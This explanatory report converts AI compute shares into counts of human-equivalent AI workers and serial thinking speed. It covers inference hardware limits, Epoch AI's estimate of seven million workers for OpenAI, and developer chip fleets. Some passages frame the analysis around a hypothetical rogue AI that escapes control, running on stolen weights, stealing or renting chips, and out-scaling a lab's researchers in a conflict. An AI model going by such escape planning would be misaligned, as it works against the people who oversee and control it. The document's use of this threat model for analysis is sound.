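# Converting a compute share into numbers of AI workers and thinking speed

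## What compute, copies and thinking speed mean

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. Researchers and governments use it to compare AI developers, countries and hypothetical escaped AI systems. They often express it as a compute share, which is one side's percentage of a total, such as all the AI chips in operation. If a rogue system (an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation) holds 1% of the world's AI chips, converting that share means estimating how many human workers the system's output would match and how fast each of its copies would think.

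*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, gives a rough total of 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025. One H100e is the amount of compute with the same peak calculating rate as one Nvidia H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2024. Buyers need a few months to install chips, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100e were running at that date, and 1% of that is 120,000 to 160,000. The world's stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow two to three times again in 2026.

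### How a model produces text

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two of the model's small processing nodes. Developers set the weights by training the model. They feed it enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the model makes a mistake. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

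Inference means running a model after training, when its weights no longer change. It takes much less hardware than training. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* describes one machine with eight Blackwell chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (the weights plus a few other learned numbers). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Anyone who copies that file can use the model without paying for training and with a tiny fraction of the chips that training required, so a rogue system with stolen weights could get by on inference compute alone.

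Models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of an English word. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI counts and bills this reasoning as output, even if the user never sees it. Tokens are therefore a crude but usable unit of thought as well as of text.

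A model generates output tokens one after another. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, illustrates this with a line of Poe. Given the words "Once upon a midnight", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a high one for "dreary". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token depends on the one just chosen, so the chips cannot work out the hundredth token before the ninety-ninth exists.

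When reading a prompt, the chips can process all its tokens at once because the whole text is there from the start. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode. During prefill, the system also stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reread the entire text at each step of decode.

Serial speed, the number of tokens per second that one copy produces, is much like a person's speed of thought. Ten copies can work on ten problems, but they cannot split a single chain of reasoning if each step needs the result of the last. Diffusion models, which draft all their tokens together and then refine the draft over several passes, are an exception (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). The arithmetic below assumes the usual kind of model, which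 writes one token at a time.

### One set of weights, many copies

A copy here is one independent stream of the model's work. It doesn't need its own set of weights on its own chips, because many copies can share the same loaded weights. At each decode step, the chip reads the weights from memory, applies them to the newest token of every copy it is serving, and produces the next token for each. Engineers call the copies processed together a batch.

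The copies cannot share a KV cache, because each has its own text. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) considers a hypothetical future model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. The chip holds those 5 terabytes once, however many copies it serves. Another 11 terabytes can hold the private caches of 440 copies, at about 25 gigabytes each.

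Two properties of a chip limit how quickly it can run an AI model. Its calculating rate is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read from its memory per second. According to imec, Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and read about 8 trillion bytes per second, so it can do roughly 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing text for a single copy of the model needs only about one operation per byte, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

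Batching puts them to work. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses the simplest case, a short text and a model that fits on one chip, as a comparison of two times:

time per token = the larger of
- bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth
- 2 × number of weights × copies in the batch ÷ calculating rate

A B200 running a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights (140 billion bytes ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second). The arithmetic for one copy to produce one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the chip can do the arithmetic for around 280 copies in the time it needs to read the weights once. A lone copy would get 57 tokens per second, and so would each of 280 copies, for a total of about 16,000 tokens per second. Beyond about 280 copies, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and every added copy slows the others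 down.

Real systems fall short of this ideal, partly because the formula leaves out the KV cache. The chip has to read every copy's cache at every step, and the caches grow with the length of the text. According to imec, memory bandwidth becomes the limit again when many copies work on long texts, even with batching. This applies to AI agents on long projects, the kind of work that matters most for comparing AI systems with employees.

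Specialists disagree somewhat about which limit matters most. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory constrains language models more than arithmetic does. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the rate at which Nvidia's chips do high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Erdil argues that for large models spread over many chips, the delay in passing results between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. On either view, a chip's calculating rate alone is a poor guide to how much text it can produce.

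The H100e measures a chip's calculating rate, not its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI converts every chip in its database of chip owners by its peak rate on 8-bit numbers, and warns that chips differ in their strengths. Dean uses H100e for the world's stock of chips but switches to memory bandwidth when estimating how many copies a company can run. The choice makes little difference for the B200, which has about 2.5 times the calculating rate of an H100 and 2.2 times the bandwidth. It matters more for the specialised inference chip that Dean projects for 2027, which would equal 100 H100s in calculating rate and 200 in bandwidth. Two sides with equal compute shares could then differ by a factor of two in the output their memory allows.

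### The formulas

Throughput (T) is the total number of tokens per second that a group of chips writes, summed over all copies. Write N for the number of copies, s for the serial speed of each, and r for the token rate of a human thinker. Then:

- throughput: T = N × s
- speed multiple: S = s ÷ r
- human-equivalent workers: W = T ÷ r = N × S

The speed multiple is how many times faster one copy thinks than a person does. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's work, on tasks the AI can do. The two expressions for W agree because (N × s) ÷ r equals N × (s ÷ r).

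Suppose 1,000 chips each write 500 tokens per second, for a total throughput of 500,000 tokens per second. Let r be 10 tokens per second, a round number that equals about 450 words a minute, close to Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human thought. Then W is 50,000. The operator could run 50,000 copies at human speed, or 2,500 copies that each think 20 times faster.

| Quantity | Many copies | Fast copies |
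|---|---|---|
| Throughput, T | 500,000 tokens/s | 500,000 tokens/s |
| Copies, N | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Serial speed, s | 10 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s |
| Speed multiple, S | 1 | 20 |
| Human-equivalent workers, W | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The fast-copies column assumes that throughput stays the same when the copies speed up. On real chips it falls, because faster copies mean smaller batches, which leave arithmetic units idle more of the time. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports tests on a newer Nvidia chip, which produced 2,207 tokens per second when each user got 30 tokens per second, and 592 when each user got 200. If the invented chips lost the same proportion, the 2,500 fast copies would shrink to about 670 and W to about 13,000.

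Published throughput figures also need care because T counts only the tokens that the copies write, whereas the SemiAnalysis totals include the tokens they read. The SemiAnalysis test used eight prompt tokens for every answer token. Dividing 2,207 by 30 gives 74 copies per chip, but only about a ninth of the 2,207 tokens are output, so the true number is closer to eight.

W also counts workers who are thinking at the same instant. A copy can run all day, while an employee works about eight hours, so an estimate that compares AI output with a person's working day will be about three times higher for the same chips. W does not measure speed either. The 50,000 slow copies would be better at searching thousands of programs for security flaws, which splits easily into parts, while the fast ones would be better at a long chain of reasoning or at reacting to an opponent. Epoch AI says its own estimate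 of the AI workforce glosses over how fast the systems run.

### What a compute share leaves out

A compute share doesn't show how the chips are used, or whether their owner's AI laboratory can use them. Epoch AI notes that much of Google's compute is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere. A laboratory then divides the compute it does have among several jobs. Dean projects that a leading AI company at the end of 2027 will use 20% of its compute for training runs, 22% for generating training data, 35% for research experiments, 13% for serving customers and 6% for running AI researchers.

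With that split, the company in the invented example has 60 of its 1,000 chips running AI researchers, or 3,000 human-equivalent workers. A rogue system with the same number of chips but no customers or training runs could use them all for inference and have 50,000. This comparison overstates the rogue system's advantage, since the company could move chips between jobs in an emergency and the copies serving its customers also do useful work. Still, on the day a conflict began, the rogue system could have nearly 17 times as many workers as the company had AI researchers, despite their equal compute shares.

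A compute share also doesn't specify which model the chips run. Each token takes about two operations per active weight (a weight the model uses for that token), so a larger model writes fewer tokens on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, a sixfold range for a single model whose size outsiders have to guess. A smaller model would write more tokens, though each might be less useful.

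The output of a set of chips also depends on utilisation, the fraction of their peak capacity that does useful work. Epoch AI assumes between 5% and 30% for inference, a sixfold range. Together with the sixfold range in compute per token, this makes the output of the same chips vary by up to a factor of 36.

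## A complete conversion, from OpenAI's chips to seven million workers

In the Epoch AI post *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) convert the chips OpenAI had in autumn 2025 into a number of human-equivalent workers, or "digital workers". Their median estimate is 7 million. To get it, they estimate how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day and divide that by the number of tokens that match one person's working day. They call the calculation speculative, and several of its inputs are little better than informed guesses.

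### From chips to tokens

Using reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 800,000 and 1.4 million. About 44% of this compute, or roughly 480,000 H100e, went to running models (inference), and the rest went to training and experiments.

An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 480,000 of them running at full capacity for 24 hours would do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 5% to 30%, based partly on its own estimates for the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. At that utilisation, the chips would do between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a day, and Epoch AI uses a round 10²⁵.

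The estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token rests on a guess that it has 50 to 300 billion active weights. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by 100 to 600 billion operations per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI widens to 10 to 100 trillion.

This division assumes that calculating rate limits output. Epoch AI says in a footnote that its method would reflect the memory limit on long texts as lower utilisation, and that a more careful estimate could count a laboratory's total memory bandwidth directly. The choice of measure matters more as chips change. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of the chips sold to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit calculating rate grew only 2.6-fold.

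Epoch AI also estimated the token count from ChatGPT usage. ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.627 billion in June 2025, a 5.8-fold rise. Three more months of growth at that rate gives about 4 billion a day by September 2025. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. It then added 25% for the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. This is within the range estimated from the chips.

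The message counts come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers only consumer plans, so ChatGPT's business customers are missing (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). The allowance for the API also looks low. OpenAI (2025) put the API's traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, about twice the 4 trillion that Epoch AI allowed. OpenAI announced that figure on 6 October, three days after Epoch AI's post (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). Using the larger figure raises the total only to about 25 trillion, or less if OpenAI was counting prompts as well as answers.

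The average message length matters more. 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, much longer than most chat answers, so the figure presumably includes hidden reasoning or earlier parts of the conversation that the model rereads. At 1,000 tokens per message, the same calculation would give only 5 trillion tokens a day.

As a last check, Epoch AI points to Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or somewhat over 30 trillion a day. Google has different products, and "processed" normally includes the tokens a model reads, so the comparison shows only that the estimate for OpenAI is plausible in size.

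Epoch AI blended the chip-based and message-based estimates into one distribution with a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. That median is almost the same as the message-based figure and is near the bottom of the chip-based range.

### What a workday costs in tokens

To convert 19 trillion tokens into workers, Epoch AI needed a price for a human workday. It tried two.

One way to convert tokens into workers is based on the speed of human thought. People think far more than they speak or write, so Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token does as much work as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubts.

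The other estimate of the tokens in a worker's day comes from tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, maintains a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers.

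At 380 words a minute, an hour of human thought comes to about 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 therefore used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as the programmer would have "thought" in the same hour. Even so, at $10 per million output tokens, the hour's work cost $1 to $10, compared with the $50 to $100 that Epoch AI supposes a software engineer might earn for it.

For translation, however, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. There is therefore no single rate for converting between human and machine tokens, which is why Epoch AI says it combines the two prices instead of choosing one.

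| Price of a workday | Tokens per workday | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, cheapest | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, dearest | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Price implied by the combined median | 2.7 million | 7 million |

The last row is calculated backwards from Epoch AI's result. Its figure of 2.7 million tokens is close to 2.5 million, the geometric mean of the two ends of the METR range (0.8 million and 8 million). So in practice the software tasks determine the median of 7 million workers, and thinking speed mostly raises the upper end of the interval.

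That makes the weaknesses of the software-task token estimate important. Multiplying an hour's tokens by eight assumes that a day-long job uses no more tokens than eight separate hour-long ones, but an agent on a long job has to keep more material in view and may spend tokens recovering from earlier mistakes. The estimate also applies to software work by a 2025 model. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests watching whether future systems stay between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per workday. The top of that range would reduce the 7 million workers by a large factor.

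### What the seven million leave out

Epoch AI applies its count only to "the tasks that AIs are able to perform today", and it warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. Most jobs include some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, however many tokens it uses. If a model can write a report but can't find out which of three colleagues has the right data, a thousand more copies won't get the report finished.

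This gap has narrowed since 2025 but hasn't closed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff tried six models on tasks from their own work (*Our latest work*, 2026). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met its standard for an employee.

Even so, Epoch AI thinks its method will give a lower bound on AI's economic effect as models improve, because the models will also do things that no person can. That holds only if the token price doesn't change.

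The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the companies building the most advanced models employ something like 10,000 people between them. Epoch AI considers 7 million workers few compared with the whole economy, but thinks they might greatly speed up AI research if a company put them all on it. The company would first have to take them away from its customers. The median of 19 trillion tokens is so close to the message-based count that it mostly consists of work OpenAI's models were already doing for other people. The same chips could produce more if demand filled their idle hours, but how much more depends on how far utilisation could rise above the assumed 5% to 30%.

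The estimate of seven million workers on 480,000 H100e works out to about 15 workers per H100e, for a model like GPT-5 and the software of 2025. At that rate, 1% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025 would have supported around 2 million workers if used only for inference.

### Where the width comes from

The 90% interval for the estimate of 7 million workers runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of about 750. Four of the inputs have stated ranges.

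| Input | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100e | 1.75 |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

The price of a workday is the largest source of uncertainty. If each range were a 90% interval and the errors were independent, it would account for about two thirds of the total variance on a logarithmic scale. The number of chips, which news reports tend to focus on, would account for less than 2%.

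If OpenAI published its exact daily token count and it was 19 trillion, three of the four rows would no longer matter, but the estimate would still range from 2.4 million to 80 million workers.

The printed ranges don't quite reach Epoch AI's lower limit of 400,000 workers. Dividing the lowest chip-based estimate, 10 trillion tokens, by the most tokens per workday, 8 million, gives 1.25 million workers, about three times that limit. Dividing the highest estimate, 100 trillion tokens, by 240,000 tokens per workday gives about 420 million workers, slightly above the upper limit. The calculation behind the post must therefore include lower token totals or more tokens per workday than the text mentions.

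Some of this uncertainty doesn't matter when comparing two sides. If both run the same model on the same kind of work, the compute needed for a workday is the same for each, so the ratio between their workforces doesn't depend on it. The ratio still depends on utilisation, which could differ a lot between a company serving millions of customers and an operator with one long list of jobs.

A year later, Epoch AI used a method that doesn't rely on the token price. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use memory shipments to estimate how many agents the world's new chips could run at once, then count the hours those agents would work. The work is still hard to value, because an hour of an agent's time may not be worth the same as an hour of a person's.

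### The missing speed

Epoch AI's calculation doesn't include serial speed, so the 7 million workers could correspond to many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second. That is enough for 22 million copies writing 10 tokens a second or, if total throughput stayed the same, 2.2 million copies writing 100.

The number of tokens assumed per workday also affects how fast a copy is relative to a person. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second is 12 times as fast as a person who thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. But if a workday takes 2.7 million tokens, as the median implies, the same copy needs seven and a half hours to do a person's eight-hour day, so it is barely faster than the person. Lowering the estimate from 80 million workers to 7 million therefore also cuts the speed multiple by a factor of 11,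 though the chips and the copies are the same.

Dean forecasts copies and speed separately. He expects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. By W = N × S, that is 50 million human-equivalent workers. He assumes humans think at 10 words a second, while Epoch AI assumes 6.3, so on Epoch AI's scale the speed multiple would be about 80.

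### The comparison with the brain

Other forecasters have counted digital workers by dividing the available compute by the compute of a human brain. If OpenAI can do 10²⁵ operations a day and a brain does 10¹⁵ a second, OpenAI's chips match about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate.

The factor of 500 is wrong. Seven million is 70 times 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded quotient of 116,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million workers, and the post's subtitle, as given in the listing for Denain and colleagues, includes the phrase "tens of millions of digital workers". Perhaps both phrases are left over from an earlier draft with a higher median.

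The corrected factor still compares digital workers who work eight hours a day, as Epoch AI counts them, with brains that run for 24. Counting eight hours a day for the brains too gives about 350,000 workers and reduces the gap to a factor of 20. Epoch AI calls both approaches highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many operations a second a brain performs. If it performed 5 × 10¹³, the two estimates would match.

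## How much inference compute a side has and how many tokens it yields

The count of 7 million workers started from an estimate, based on news reports, that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100e in autumn 2025. Better evidence came in September 2026, when Epoch AI published chip estimates for five leading developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. If its stock grew at a constant percentage rate over that year, it had about 1.2 million at the end of September 2025, which is close to the earlier estimate.

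### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its compute over time as electrical power. Its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in December 2023, 0.6 GW a year later, and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert those figures to H100e.

The conversion starts with whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment, or gross power, which also covers cooling and other parts of the building. Epoch AI thinks IT power is about 90% likely, partly because gross power would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100 equivalents (H100e). After small corrections for rounding and possible errors, its central estimate is 1,950 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

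Counting each chip's share of the server and network, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts. The GB200 does as much computation as 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100e of the older chips or 1,210 H100e of the newer ones. The power rating on a chip's data sheet is too low to use here, because Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

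OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling, with a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. That gives about 945 H100e per megawatt for the H100 and Blackwell generations, or 1.84 million H100e in total. The full model also includes older, less efficient chips and gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

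The power estimate can be checked against spending. Dividing a developer's annual spending on cloud compute by the hourly price of an H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of H100e it rents. This gives 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, close to the power estimate. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI trusts the power estimate more because converting a year's spending into a fleet size on a given day takes more guesswork.

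### Five fleets

Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e, median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
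| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at two sites |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has the narrowest interval because its parent company has published chip counts for its Colossus data centres near Memphis. Epoch AI's methodology page has a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

The Anthropic figure is based on an OpenAI memo to investors, according to which Anthropic had 1.4 GW. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver fewer H100e per megawatt than Blackwell. Epoch AI acknowledges that the memo may be biased and doesn't fit well with Anthropic's reported cloud bill. Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but by the memo's figures it had about 75% of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain some of the difference. Estimates for individual sites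 partly support the total, since two Amazon campuses together probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e.

To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI started with the 5 million H100 equivalents that Google owned and estimated that 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall. It calls its equivalent guess for Meta "vibe-sy".

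### Owned, rented and used

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware in that table and rent the rest, mostly from large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A ranking by ownership therefore leaves out two of the three developers with the most available compute, and it overstates DeepMind's compute because its parent company rents many of its chips to other firms.

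Renting chips can move compute from one side to another without changing who owns them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, whose own AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026 and that the deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million.

Cloud companies also run other firms' models on their own chips to serve their own customers. Counting the chips Microsoft uses for OpenAI models might increase OpenAI's fleet by up to 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI didn't pay for them and perhaps couldn't have switched them to research. It counts the equivalent chips for Anthropic, perhaps 10% of that company's compute, because Anthropic does pay for them. Both choices follow the companies' accounting, so the two fleets are measured slightly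 differently.

Epoch AI counts the capacity available to each developer and doesn't model how busy it is, so a chip that a developer "uses" in these estimates may be idle.

### The total behind a share

Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give several possible totals, and each gives OpenAI a different share. The number of chips running depends on how long buyers took to install them:

| Total | H100e | OpenAI's share |
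|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 9% |
| Chips running, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 11% |
| Chips running, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 15% |
| Chips used by the five developers | 6.1 million | 28% |

A share of chips sold is useful for estimating who could have compute next year. For a conflict that starts today, the share of chips already running matters more. The last row compares OpenAI only with its main competitors, though it is easy to mistake for a share of the world's compute.

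Changing the delay can change both the five developers' compute and the total. The developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 51% of a 12 million total. But Google's and Meta's figures also depend on how many of their chips have been installed, and with the same two-quarter delay the five would have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five together probably had less than half of the world's running compute.

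The rest of the world's chips are used for many things besides running leading language models, such as recommending videos and advertisements, generating images, and serving smaller developers and users of open-weight models. A rogue system could steal or rent compute on any of these chips, so the share held by leading developers doesn't limit how much it could obtain.

### What changed in 2026

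No comparable table exists yet for late 2026, but spending and power forecasts point to much larger fleets. OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI would then have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e if everything it added were Blackwell. If the world's running stock grew by a factor of two to three, it would reach 32 to 48 million H100e, and OpenAI's share would be between 11% and 21%.

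Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026, gives a firmer number for the middle of the year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Long contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, and rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. At $1.30 to $2.10 an hour, $5.6 billion buys an average of 1.2 to 2 million H100e over the quarter. The higher end is more likely, because the lower end would mean almost no growth since December, which is hard to reconcile with the Colossus deal.

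Anthropic also plans its own data centres, but it will lease the compute from partners, who will secure the sites and power and run the buildings.

### How much of the fleet runs models

Only part of a fleet produces tokens for users or AI workers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Half of a fleet of 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000 H100e for inference. The count of 7 million AI workers was based on 480,000 H100e, mostly because the fleet was smaller in the autumn.

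Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so its inference fleet was probably well below 600,000 H100e. Google doesn't publish a split for DeepMind.

The inference share is a good guide to how many tokens a developer produces now, but the developer could produce more if it had to by also running models on many of its research chips.

### One rack, two answers

An estimator can work out how many tokens those chips yield by counting arithmetic operations, by counting memory traffic, or by using the token volumes that companies report. The first two methods can give very different answers for the same machine.

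Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies both of these to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. It has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, but only 32 billion of them are active for any one token.

Nvidia sells GB200 chips in racks of 72 that work as one machine. A rack can do 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 trillion bytes a second from memory. The simplest versions of the two methods are:

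- **Operations.** Each token takes two operations per active weight, or 64 billion. Dividing 720 quadrillion by 64 billion gives about 11 million tokens a second.
- **Memory bandwidth.** Reading all 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. One copy that needs them all for each token would write about 1,150 tokens a second.

The answers differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. The gap is unusually wide for K2.6 because the model activates so few of its weights for each token. This saves arithmetic but reduces memory reads much less, because different tokens need different weights and a rack serving a large batch reads almost all of them at every step.

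The memory-based estimate is too low because it leaves out batching. If 870 copies share each read of the weights, the rack generates about 670,000 tokens a second, even after accounting for the time it spends reading each copy's KV cache.

The operations estimate is too high because it leaves out the prompt and attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Epoch AI's basic workload has 8,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 tokens of answer, so the rack processes nine tokens for each one it writes. Counting the prompt cuts the estimate from 11 million to 1.25 million. Counting attention as well lowers it to about 670,000, the same as the memory estimate.

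The match is no coincidence, because 870 copies is the point at which the two limits meet. Modern software overlaps the two kinds of work, processing the next prompts while the arithmetic units would otherwise wait for memory. The time to serve a batch of B copies is then roughly the larger of:

- arithmetic: 1.5 milliseconds × B
- memory: 869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × B

Memory is the limit below 870 copies, and arithmetic is the limit above. (Epoch AI gives two values for the arithmetic of writing, 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per copy. The formula uses 0.5, and the lower value would raise the result by about 15%.)

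| Calculation for one GB200 rack running K2.6 | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Operations, answer only | 11 million |
| Operations, with the prompt | 1.25 million |
| Operations, with the prompt and attention | 670,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, one copy | 1,150 |
| Memory bandwidth, 870 copies | 670,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate after calibration | 400,000 |

The last row reflects tests on real machines. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design. The chips in those runs reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and lost 5 milliseconds per step to delays. The fitted model also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This saves memory reads, so it helps only when memory bandwidth limits speed.

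The figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation. Before calibration, the theoretical model overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average. It was more accurate at high throughput, but the highest-throughput tests of the Kimi models ran on much less hardware than a full rack.

Counting operations works reasonably well for short texts and large batches, as long as the count includes prompts and attention. It fails when memory is the limit, as with small batches or agents with long histories. Counting memory traffic handles those cases but also requires the model's total size, the precision of its numbers, the format of its cache and the batch size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these for their best models. Anyone holding stolen weights can read all of them from the file except the batch size.

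### Why reading is cheap and remembering is expensive

A rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to read an 8,000-token prompt and about half a millisecond to write a 1,000-token answer. Reading takes roughly a quarter as much arithmetic per token as writing.

The difference in memory traffic is much larger. The rack handles the whole prompt in a single pass through the weights, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, or 868 milliseconds. The rack has to divide that time among many copies to keep each copy's share small.

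Two companies that report the same number of tokens "processed" could therefore differ greatly in how much thinking their models did, if one mainly summarised web pages and the other mainly wrote software.

Long sessions lose much of the advantage of efficient reading. The KV cache for K2.6 takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. After loading the weights, a GB200 rack has room for about 46,000 of the small caches but only 2,900 of the large ones. Each token in the longer session requires reading a 4.5-gigabyte cache, so even with perfect use of its bandwidth, the rack could produce at most 129,000 tokens a second, however many copies shared the weights.

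For attention, the model also compares each token in a prompt with the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples that part of the arithmetic. With 25,000-token prompts, the two limits meet at 130 copies instead of 870.

K2.6 already reduces the problem by storing a compressed version of the cache, which cuts memory traffic but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic during writing. Other models may handle long texts better or worse, and outsiders can't tell how the leading closed models handle them.

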